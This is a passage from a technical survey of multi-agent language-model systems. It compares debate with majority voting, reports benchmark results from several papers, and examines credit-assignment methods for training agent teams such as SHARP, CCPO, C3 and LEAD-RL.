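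But separate records for each topic need more labels. With ten topics, distinguishing a reliability of 0.70 from 0.75 on each would take 12,500 tasks per agent. A compromise that needs fewer labels is to start from the agent's overall reliability and adjust it gradually for each topic. For example, a developer could treat an overall reliability of 0.75 as 15 correct answers on 20 earlier tasks. If the agent then got nine out of ten law questions right, its estimated reliability for law would be (15 + 9)/30 = 0.80 instead of 0.90.

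Model updates create a similar conflict between using recent evidence and having enough of it. An estimate from the last 100 tasks responds quickly to changes, but at a reliability of 0.75 its standard error is about 0.04, too large to distinguish 0.70 from 0.75. Distinguishing them would take 1,250 tasks, more than any one version completes if the provider changes the model every 500. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 would still show up within a few dozen tasks. Zhang and colleagues' MiniRep tracks long-term and recent quality separately, so a recent decline can reduce an agent's weight before its long-term record would.

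A developer can also keep a fixed set of labelled tasks and run every new version on it, which requires model calls but no new labels. This works until the tasks leak into training data or stop resembling the agent's actual work. The developer should also use these runs to measure which mistakes the agents share, because an update that moves two agents onto the same underlying model may make each more reliable but the vote between them less useful.

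## When debate makes answers worse

A record of past accuracy helps a developer combine answers that agents gave separately. In a debate, agents also read each other's answers before settling on their own, so an agent that started out right can end up wrong. When this happens, the developer can try to work out which debater caused the error and reduce its influence. Skipping the debate and counting the first answers takes less work, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it loses little accuracy.

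### Why debate may change nothing on average

Their model treats an agent's belief like an urn of balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then reads the whole team's answers, including its own, and adds one ball for each. If five agents start with identical urns, their answers include three right ones on average, so the expected share of right balls is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before. More generally, if an agent has $s$ balls, a share $p$ of them right, and reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, then

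$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{sp+np}{s+n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Any one debate may move towards the right answer or away from it, but these changes cancel out on average.

The result requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds for copies of one model that all read each other, but it can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or a ring. For different models, Choi and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the team's pooled belief is a martingale if all the agents read each other and hold their beliefs equally firmly.

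A more questionable assumption is that every answer adds one ball, whatever argument comes with it. An agent in this model can't notice a mistake in a peer's proof or give one good proof more weight than four guesses, though people who favour debate expect agents to do both. The theorem therefore describes agents that only count answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether real agents do better.

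The theorem also concerns each agent's belief, but most teams vote at the end, and even in this model debate makes the vote worse. In the example, a vote of five is right 68.3% of the time before the debate. After one round, all five agents have the same urn, whose contents depend on what they happened to answer first. Their next answers are therefore correlated, and the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. *PACE* describes the limiting case, in which agents imitate each other so closely that a vote of many is no more accurate than a single answer, which is right 60% of the time in this example.

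Across the 14 pairings mentioned earlier, of two models with seven benchmarks, a two-round debate averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a vote among five answers. Longer debates did worse, averaging 69.5% after three rounds and 69.1% after five. The vote's lead over the two-round debate comes almost entirely from the four pairings with arithmetic or school mathematics, where it averages 10.8 points. On the other ten, the vote and the debate are about level on average.

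Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stays roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But for Qwen2.5 7B on arithmetic, the reported average starts at 54.0%, although a single answer from that model is right 81.4% of the time. The reported rounds seem to begin after the agents have read each other's answers once. If so, that first exchange caused most of the loss in accuracy. On formal logic, the same model's agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds, so accuracy in a real debate can fall even though the martingale model predicts that it will stay flat.

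They also found that some of debate's success in earlier studies may have come from answers that were easier for a program to read. With an older program for extracting answers from the agents' text, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When every agent had to mark its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### A threshold for debate

*PACE* allows debate to help or harm, depending on how accurate the agents already are. Let $p$ be the agents' average accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong agents that a round of debate corrects, and $m$ the share of right agents that it misleads. One round changes average accuracy by

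$$\Delta(p) = (1-p)\,c - p\,m$$

which is negative when

$$p > p^* = \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If debate corrects wrong agents at a rate of 0.2 and misleads right agents at a rate of 0.1, the threshold is an accuracy of two thirds. A team that starts at 75% gains 5 points (0.25 × 0.2) and loses 7.5 (0.75 × 0.1), so its accuracy falls to 72.5% after one round. A second round lowers it to about 70.8%, and further rounds bring it down towards 66.7%. A team that starts at 50% gains a net five points in its first round. Debate between the same agents, at the same two rates, can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

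The formula assumes that both rates stay the same no matter how many peers are right. But an agent with the right answer is probably more likely to give it up when nine peers disagree than when one does.

Debate isn't always justified below the threshold, either. If agents start with an accuracy of 0.6, one round raises their average to 0.62, whereas a majority vote of five independent answers would have an accuracy of 0.68. The team can also vote after the debate, but its answers are more correlated by then.

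### Right answers abandoned

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three agents on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with two rounds of debate and five repetitions. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Each pair of figures shows the percentage of questions the agents got right by voting before the debate, then after it.

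| Group | Common sense | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 / 74.8 | 81.4 / 82.2 | 94.0 / 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 / 58.6 | 61.6 / 57.8 | 87.6 / 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 / 39.4 | 33.6 / 24.4 | 43.6 / 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 / 50.2 | 51.8 / 43.6 | 82.6 / 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 / 65.4 | 57.8 / 63.4 | 86.8 / 90.2 |

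Across all the mixtures Wynn and colleagues tried, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are small compared with standard errors of about two points. They found that agents often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

An agent may also abandon a right answer when it revises its work without any influence from peers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of peers from the effect of revision. They compared two conditions that differed only in whether the agents communicated. In both, ten copies of a model answered each question, revised twice and then voted. In the debate, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before revising. In the comparison, called isolated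 self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer.

They used harder versions of the mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks. The threshold in the table is calculated by applying *PACE*'s formula to the rates in the two columns before it. The last two columns show the accuracy of the final vote.

| Benchmark and model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Threshold | Debate | Self-correction |
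|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Knowledge, Ministral 3 8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

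Self-correction scored higher in all six cases, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly for reading other agents' messages.

In mathematics, debate improved the Qwen team's answers, but revising alone improved them more, so an improvement during a debate is weak evidence for debating. Qwen's agents were right 56.1% of the time after the last round, well below the threshold of 73%, so debate was still correcting more answers than it spoiled. The agents changed 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones in debate and 6.2% when they revised alone, so peers can't be responsible for most of that loss.

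Ministral's mathematics results are much worse. In 100 cases, self-correction gave the right answer and debate didn't. In 56 of those, most of the agents were right before the debate began, so a vote at that point would have succeeded. Removing the messages raised the team's accuracy by 27.6 points, so the messages as a whole had a difference reward of −27.6 points. Dividing that loss among ten copies with the same instructions wouldn't tell the developer which one to change.

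Debate can do harm even when it barely changes accuracy. On the knowledge questions, at least one of the ten Llama agents had the right answer 89.3% of the time after self-correction but only 69.3% of the time after debate, so a verifier would less often have a right answer to find. In the *PACE* experiment with five copies of Llama, the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled far more often after debate.

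Bertalanič and Fortuna tested mainly small models, and some of the harm came from a limit on output length. When Ministral's agents were limited to 350 tokens on the knowledge questions, 82% of their final debate outputs broke off before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens, the setting used in the table, reduced debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3. On mathematics, a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, lost none of its right answers in debate but still scored lower with debate (58.6%) than with self-correction (63.0%). Its debaters agreed quickly and corrected too few mistakes.

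### Weighting the messages

Giving more weight to messages from agents that are likely to be right could keep other agents from being misled. Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but in these models it barely distinguishes right agents from wrong ones. Before the debate, Qwen's right agents reported an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100 and its wrong agents 97.6. With weights this close, four wrong agents still outvote three right ones. Debate made confidence even less informative in most cases. After debating mathematics questions, Ministral's agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 and were right 14.4% of the time.

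Track records are a better signal when the agents are different models, and using them requires assigning credit to individual agents. But they may be a reason to drop the debate altogether. In Wynn and colleagues' group with one agent of each kind, debate raised accuracy on general knowledge from 57.8% to 63.4%, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. The formula for optimal weights would give GPT-4o mini more weight than the other two agents combined. Copies of one model have no stable differences for a track record to measure. In the tests of credibility scores with hostile agents, which did use track records, a simple majority vote also did better on school mathematics.

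Choi and colleagues tried two fixes that use the majority answer instead of individual records, so neither needs individual credit. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers again. Both raised Qwen's two-round average from about 73% to 76%, but a plain vote on the first answers, without any debate, scored 76.9%. On these figures, neither fix is worth the extra computation.

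They also tested an ideal version in which an agent that reaches the right answer never changes it. With this rule, a five-round debate averaged 82.9%, so preventing agents from abandoning right answers would help a great deal. But the rule requires a way to tell which answers are right, and a system that had one could accept a right answer as soon as it appeared.

An imperfect verifier could still keep debate from making answers worse by checking each change of answer. Suppose that, without a verifier, a round corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, as in the earlier example. If the verifier lets through 95% of the corrections but only 10% of the changes from right to wrong, those rates become 19% and 1%. The accuracy above which debate does harm then rises from 67% to 95%, and a team with 75% accuracy gains four percentage points in a round instead of losing 2.5. The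 check doesn't depend on which agent made the change, so this repair doesn't require individual credit either. But *PACE* recommends that any comparison give the independent agents the same verifier, which they could use to choose among their answers.

### Showing agents fewer or more varied messages

A developer can also limit what each agent reads. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent read two random peers instead of nine, debate used 8,251 tokens per mathematics question instead of 18,240, and accuracy was about the same, at 59.7%. Self-correction scored 61.0% and used 5,396 tokens. On the knowledge questions, debate scored 60.7% with either two or nine peers, six points below self-correction.

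Choosing messages for their variety might work better than choosing them at random. An agent that sees one message for each distinct answer can't simply follow the majority and has to compare the arguments. But it also loses useful evidence, namely how many agents reached each answer. If six agents independently reach one answer and three others reach three different ones, the agent sees four messages that look equally well supported, whereas a vote would pick the answer with six supporters. Choosing for variety helps only if agents judge arguments well enough to make up for the missing counts.

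Making the first answers more varied doesn't seem to be enough to make debate better than self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's sampling more random, which reduced agreement among the first answers on mathematics from 58.4% to 49.5%. After the debate, agreement was around 83% with either setting. With the more varied answers, debate scored 59.3% on mathematics and self-correction scored 60.7%. On the knowledge questions, debate scored higher, 61.7% to 60.0%, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Selecting varied messages requires measuring how much they differ, but it doesn't require estimating what each agent contributed.

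### Debating only when votes disagree

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested a rule that takes three votes first and holds a debate only if all three differ. They used two small models and 300 MuSiQue questions. The debate had two agents and a moderator. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended on how far the votes agreed:

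| Three votes | Questions | Vote correct | Debate correct | Only debate correct | Only vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

Debate rarely does harm when all three votes differ, because there is no majority answer to overturn. But on 31 of the 47 questions that debate got right and the vote got wrong, at least two votes agreed, so the rule never sends them to debate. Debating every question on which at least two votes agree would spoil slightly more answers than it would correct.

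The rule scored 45.0% with Llama, compared with 43.7% for always debating, the best fixed method for that model. With Ministral 3 8B it scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for always voting. Both gains could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals include zero (−3.7 to +5.3 points for Llama and −1.7 to +4.0 for Ministral). Rules that also used the length of the question and its context did no better.

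A perfect rule for choosing between the vote and the debate would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%. Some of that apparent room for improvement is due to chance, because even two runs of the same method get different questions right.

Debate also used more tokens than voting. Every method could write up to 960 tokens per question, but votes typically used about 26 to 117 and debates 422 to 518. On the questions where the votes all differed, debate may have won because it generated more text. A fairer test would use the same number of tokens for more votes on those questions, which would probably also break the tie.

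This rule needs no individual credit, because it depends only on whether the answers agree. Its main weakness is that it misses a mistake when every vote repeats it. To find such mistakes, Hu and colleagues asked Llama to criticise its own answer whenever the votes were unanimous. Llama changed its answer in all 127 cases, so the test couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The prompt may have caused this by asking why the answer might be wrong.

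### Where debate can still help

Most of these failures come from agents that read the same question, have no private information, and try to agree. Defenders of debate can reasonably object that communication helps least in this setting.

When agents hold different evidence, a vote can do much worse than a debate. In *PACE*'s Hidden Profile task, 30 votes from agents with partial evidence were right 1.0% of the time, while a debate using nearly the same number of tokens was right 18.2% of the time. The debate still did worse than guessing, partly because agents followed each other. An agent whose four peers all named the misleading option abandoned it only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages it received were about a different question. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. Individual credit could be useful here.

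Different models may make different mistakes and so catch each other's. In *PACE*, adding Qwen agents to a Llama team reduced the correlation between the agents' successes by 0.175, but improved the vote by only 0.3 points. Choi and colleagues instead gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, a two-round debate scored 84.2% and a vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, where the roles included lawyer and economist, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%. Combining different models may still be worthwhile when they are about equally good, but a weighted vote can get much of the benefit of their differences without the agents exchanging messages.

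Debate can also be used to help a judge supervise AI systems, rather than to reach consensus. Wynn and colleagues point out that researchers first proposed it for this purpose, with debaters exposing contradictions that the judge might miss. If the debaters have to defend opposite answers, they can't fail by agreeing too soon, and the judge can benefit from an argument even if neither debater changes its answer. The comparisons with voting don't test this use.

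A judge's verdict also assigns individual credit by giving each debater its own score. But the score rewards persuading the judge, even when the debater is wrong. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge, also a language model, often chose the false answer, which would have given the credit to the wrong debater.

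## Training a team: shared reward, frozen agents or individual credit

Agents in a debate may abandon correct answers partly because nobody has trained them to work together. Training could teach them when to rely on each other, but it takes a lot of computation that a developer could instead use to train a single agent.

Su and Wu (2026) show that training a team takes fewer samples when its subtasks are independent, and that dependence between subtasks erodes this gain. Suppose a task has two parts, with ten possible methods for each. If each part has its own score, ten runs are enough to try every method, because each run tests one method for each part. If the best method for one part depends on the method used for the other, the developer may have to try all 100 combinations. A single agent can also benefit from independence if its developer scores the two parts separately.

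*Who Deserves the Reward?* allows a fairly direct comparison because it tests a trained single agent as well as trained teams of a planner and workers. All of them used the Qwen3 8B model and answered questions with tools such as web search.

| Design | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 24.8% |
| Team, untrained | 26.3% |
| Single agent, trained | 27.9% |
| Team, trained on a shared reward | 30.8% |
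| Team, trained with SHARP | 32.6% |

The trained single agent did better than the untrained team, so comparing a trained team with an untrained single agent would exaggerate the benefit of teamwork. The team trained with a shared reward scored 2.9 points higher on average than the trained single agent, mostly because of FRAMES, where it scored 37.1% to the single agent's 30.2%. The two tied on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites. The experiments don't equalise computation, so part of the team's lead may come from using more of it.

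### Shared reward in small teams

The noise that agents cause each other grows with the size of the team, so a shared reward should work best in small ones. Li and colleagues trained their pairs of a thinker and a solver both with a shared reward and with CCPO. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results were:

| Model | Before training | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
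| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 4B (base model) | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

On average, CCPO gained 12.6 points over the untrained pairs, and the shared reward alone gained 11.1. Without the last model, whose accuracy rose much more than the others', the gains were 5.8 and 4.2 points. CCPO was ahead in every row, but by at most 2.2 points. Each score comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about 2 points. Across the study's 33 comparisons, which cover five benchmarks and two training algorithms, CCPO scored higher in 20, the shared reward scored higher in 10, and 3 were ties. CCPO also used more computation, so these results give little reason to replace a shared reward in a team of two.

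A shared reward can still go wrong with two agents. One of the two agents in ReMA became idle, and *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse failure. The researchers trained a reasoner to write a plan and an actor to write the solution. One of their methods, MAGRPO, gives every message in a run the same credit. After 250 training steps with it, the pair scored 89.0% on MATH500, up from 88.5%. By the end of training, it scored 1.9%, and its responses ran on until they hit the length limit. This was one training run, and five runs with a shorter length limit didn't collapse. A developer who saves and tests intermediate versions can also return to one from before the collapse.

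### Training only the orchestrator

Another way to avoid dividing credit is to train only one of the agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator trained this way to direct a swarm of subagents. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats their reports like web search results. The reports influence what the orchestrator does next, but the algorithm never adjusts the subagents that wrote them, so a run's outcome can't discourage a subagent's good search or reinforce a bad one.

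The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The main part of the reward, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. With that score alone, an orchestrator may learn to do everything itself without exploring what delegation could achieve. The Kimi Team therefore added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a bonus for creating subagents. An orchestrator can earn this bonus by creating many subagents that do nothing useful, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. The weights on these two added rewards, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the score for the final result.

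Freezing the subagents makes the orchestrator's training more stable, because they no longer change while it learns. But they still add noise to its score. If a subagent happens to miss a fact, the orchestrator gets a low score even if its instructions were good. The orchestrator's decisions also still share one final score, so the temporal credit problem remains.

The swarm scored higher than the same model working alone on all three benchmarks in the report:

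| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find information) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Most of the swarm's 17.8-point lead on BrowseComp disappears when the single agent can clear its context. With a rule that discards its history when the context overflows, the single agent scored 74.9%, 3.5 points behind the swarm. Moonshot designed its own benchmark to reward splitting tasks into parallel parts, so the swarm's large lead there is weak evidence about other work.

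The budgets weren't equal either. The Kimi Team limited the number of steps along the longest branch, not the total number of steps. If ten subagents each take 20 steps at the same time, this measure counts 20 steps, although the subagents took 200 in total. That makes sense for a user who cares about waiting time, and on WideSearch the swarm reached the same quality in a third to less than a quarter of the single agent's time. But the comparison doesn't show whether a single agent with the swarm's total computation would do as well. The single agent was the same trained model, and the comparison doesn't include a model whose orchestrator training was replaced with training to work alone.

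### Credit by removing an agent

SHARP and CCPO train every agent and estimate each agent's contribution by removing one at a time. SHARP hides one worker's output, has the rest of the team answer without it, and calculates the worker's difference reward. Although SHARP's full name refers to Shapley values, it doesn't average over different coalitions.

In an example from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the question was about a population percentage from 1931. A worker looked it up and correctly reported 92%. When the worker's report was hidden, the planner guessed 85% from memory. The worker's credit was the reward with its report minus the reward without it, or 1 − 0 = 1.

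SHARP adds 0.9 times this credit to 0.9 times the team's score, plus up to 0.1 for valid tool calls. Apart from the tool calls, a worker can get four different rewards:

| | Team succeeds | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the worker changes the result | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Removing the worker changes nothing | 0.9 | 0 |

A worker that contributes nothing to a successful run still gets 0.9, so SHARP reduces the reward for idleness but doesn't eliminate it. This matters because most calls to a worker make no difference to the result. After training, removing a worker made the result worse in 13.0% of calls, better in 4.4%, and no different in the remaining 83% or so.

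Removing the planner would leave no team, so SHARP gives the planner a share of its workers' average credit, counting negative credits as zero. In a failed run, a planner that assigned a harmful subtask therefore gets the same credit as one whose workers made no difference. The shared part of the reward is 0 in both cases, so the two planners' rewards can differ only because of their tool calls.

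CCPO has the same difficulty with the solver. Removing the thinker is easy, because the solver can answer the question directly, but removing the solver leaves no answer. Li and colleagues therefore trained the solver on a mixture of the pair's score and the score the solver gets alone. When they removed the thinker from three of the trained pairs, accuracy on MATH500 dropped by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The thinker helped, but removing it also saves tokens that the solver could use for more attempts. Li and colleagues didn't train a single agent for comparison, so their results don't show whether training a pair was the best use of the computation.

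The extra runs nearly double training time. SHARP took 1,345 seconds per training batch when it estimated credit for every worker, and 684 seconds when it estimated none. Accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, a gain of only seven or eight questions on the 200-question test. The trained team also used about 9% fewer tokens per question, so a team that answers many questions might save enough computation to make up for the longer training. But a developer could also use the extra time to train the team for longer on a shared reward, and the experiments don't test that alternative.

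### Credit by replacing one message

Chen and colleagues propose a method, C3, that compares each message with others the same agent could have written. To evaluate a plan, C3 goes back to just before the planner wrote it, has the planner write several alternatives, and runs the rest of the team from each one until the task is finished.

This requires being able to return to that moment exactly. Let $\tau$ be the recorded trace up to that point and $S$ the complete state of the system, meaning everything that affects what happens next. The condition is that for every message $a$ that C3 might insert,

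$$P(\text{rest of the run},\, R \mid a, \tau) = P(\text{rest of the run},\, R \mid a, S)$$

where $R$ is the final score. In other words, once the trace is known, nothing else about the past makes any difference. Chen and colleagues call this the trace being the state. Their own teams meet the condition because each agent reads only the question, earlier messages and fixed instructions.

For other teams, the trace also has to include what tools returned, what was in memory, and which agent the orchestrator chose to act next. If a tool gives random results, C3 can draw a new result, which adds noise without biasing the estimate. But if an agent has changed a customer's database, restoring the old text in the context doesn't undo the change, and the guarantee no longer applies.

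Suppose C3 samples $n$ alternative messages and finishes the task $c$ times from each. Let $\hat{Q}_j$ be the average score after message $j$. The credit for that message is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

which is its average score minus the average for the other messages. If four plans lead to 4, 3, 2 and 1 successes out of four attempts each, their average scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The best plan gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the worst gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The other two get about 0.17 and −0.17.

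The estimate is unbiased because each average is correct in expectation, and the other messages are a random sample of what the agent normally writes. The baseline excludes the message being scored because a good message would otherwise raise the baseline it is compared with.

### Why removing an agent gives a different answer

Agents rarely or never receive an empty message in normal runs. Suppose a solver succeeds 60% of the time with a typical plan and 40% of the time with an empty message instead. A plan that leads to success 50% of the time is worse than the planner's usual work, and C3 gives it a credit of about 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Measuring credit by removing the planner's message gives the same plan 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. More runs don't correct this positive credit, because they only make the estimate of the 40% more precise.

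Chen and colleagues prove that this error shifts the credit of every alternative plan by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' proof that subtracting the score without an agent leaves that agent's average update unchanged. But the shift matters when a developer compares credit between agents. If an empty message confuses the solver more than it confuses the checker, the planner looks more valuable than it should.

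They also measured the shift at 150 points in a team of three. At the 52 points where the reasoner's message had a strong influence and the alternatives differed in value, the shift averaged only +0.02. Individual shifts were larger, averaging 0.20 in absolute size, but some of this is chance because each estimate comes from few runs.

Removing an agent is still the right test for a developer who wants to know whether to keep it. C3 gives each of a planner's plans a credit of about zero if they are all equally good or all equally useless. So although it can help the planner write better plans, it can't show that the team would save money without a planner.

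### How the budget limits individual credit

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the final score when the team finishes the task repeatedly from the same message. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the average for one message has variance $\sigma^2/4$. The average for the other three comes from 12 runs, so its variance is $\sigma^2/12$. The two are independent, and the variance of the credit is

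$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{12} = \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

In general, the variance of the credit is $\sigma^2 n/\big(c(n-1)\big)$. If a typical message leads to success half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the standard error of the credit is about 0.29. This error is more than half the credit of the best plan in the example and larger than the credits of the two middle plans.

The formula has no term for the number of agents, and Chen and colleagues found that it predicted the observed noise to within 10% in teams with 2 to 10 decision points (moments when an agent writes a message). But $\sigma^2$ includes the randomness of the agents that act later, so it can still grow with the team. C3 reduces this noise only by averaging over more runs.

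The developer also has to divide the budget among the team's decision points. Suppose a developer can afford 32 continuations for each question and wants four alternatives at every decision point. With two decision points, each alternative gets four continuations and the variance is $\sigma^2/3$. With four decision points, each alternative gets two and the variance is $2\sigma^2/3$, and with eight, each gets one and the variance is $4\sigma^2/3$. For a fixed number of continuations, the variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of decision points. Eight continuations can't cover five decision points, because each point needs at least two alternatives to compare.

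Larger teams also have messages that make less difference. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each alternative into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. A reliability of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none beyond chance. They tested the first message in each team:

| Team | Variance between the messages' true values | Noise in an average of four runs | Reliability |
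|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three agents in a chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five agents in a chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten agents in a chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the question, and the nine agents after it can make up for a poor restatement. The credit assigned to its messages is unbiased but almost pure noise. On these estimates, it would take about 100 continuations per message to rank them as reliably as two continuations do in the team of two. Running that many would hardly be worthwhile, since the restatements differ so little in value.

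Each continuation of an early message also involves more agents. In a chain of $K$ agents, evaluating every decision point separately takes

$$nK + nc\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

messages. With four alternatives and four continuations each, that is 24 messages for two agents, 180 for five and 760 for ten. Training ten agents on a shared reward with eight complete runs takes 80 messages. The cost of individual credit therefore grows with the square of the length of the chain, in the large teams where a shared reward works worst.

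For two agents, C3 can require fewer messages than a shared reward. In training, Chen and colleagues sampled two plans and had the actor write four solutions for each. They used the same solutions to evaluate the plans and to compare with each other, so they needed only 10 messages in total. Eight complete runs, each with one plan and one solution, have 16.

### C3 against a critic and a shared reward

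A critic, like the one in COMA, avoids extra runs by predicting how valuable a message is. Chen and colleagues tested how well a critic and C3 could rank four alternative plans at points the critic hadn't seen. Their reference was the average score over 16 new continuations of each plan. C3, using four continuations of its own, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic. A second, independent reference of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, so C3 did almost as well with only four.

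The critic was trained on the same kind of continuations that C3 uses, and two or four times as much training data didn't close the gap. But it was a small model, and a larger one might predict better. It also needed no continuations for the plans in the test, whereas C3 used 16 for each group of four plans, so the two methods didn't use equal computation at that stage.

In training, C3 competed with MAGRPO, which shares one score among all messages, and MAPPO, which uses a critic. Each method got eight scored runs per question, and the generation limit was 512 tokens per message. The scores are averages over five training runs:

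| Benchmark | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2025 (30 olympiad-qualifying problems) | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| School mathematics in Chinese (CMATH) | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| School mathematics in English (GSM8K) | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500 (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08), a lead too large to be chance. The other three differences could all be chance.

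But the lead depends heavily on the 512-token limit. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, the untrained pair scored 88.5% on MATH500. Training with C3 raised this to 89.5%, with MAGRPO to 89.0% before its collapse, and with MAPPO to 88.9%. Much of the 8.28 points may therefore come from learning to finish a solution in 512 tokens. With the higher limit, C3's clearest advantage was on AMC23, another set of competition problems, where it scored 81.1%, compared with 78.3% for MAPPO and 76.9% for MAGRPO. These scores come from one trained model per method.

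Extra computation doesn't explain C3's advantage. With the higher limit, C3 used 120 million tokens in training, 37% fewer than MAPPO's 192 million. In a chain of three agents, it used 32% fewer than MAPPO and 40% fewer than MAGRPO. But Chen and colleagues didn't train a single agent, which could also have learned to write shorter solutions. They also didn't train a team with SHARP or CCPO, so it isn't known whether replacing messages trains better teams than removing agents does.

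### Does freezing subagents leave gains behind?

Fixed subagents can't learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, tested how much this matters by further training a fine-tuned model, Ling-3-Flash, in three ways on the same data. First, they trained only the orchestrator. Second, they trained the orchestrator and subagents on a shared reward. Third, they used their own method, LEAD-RL, which trains both and adjusts the credit for each subagent's report.

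LEAD-RL doesn't rerun anything. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads each report together with the subagent's instructions, the evidence it found and the correct answer to the question. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful without seeing the team's final answer. If it is less than 80% confident in a helpful or harmful label, the report counts as neutral. The label then limits how the team's result affects the subagent. If $A$ is the team's advantage, which is positive when a run did better than other runs on the same question, the subagent gets

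$$g(A) = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if its report was helpful} \\ A & \text{if it was neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it was harmful} \end{cases}$$

before a scaling step that prevents runs with many subagents from having too much influence.

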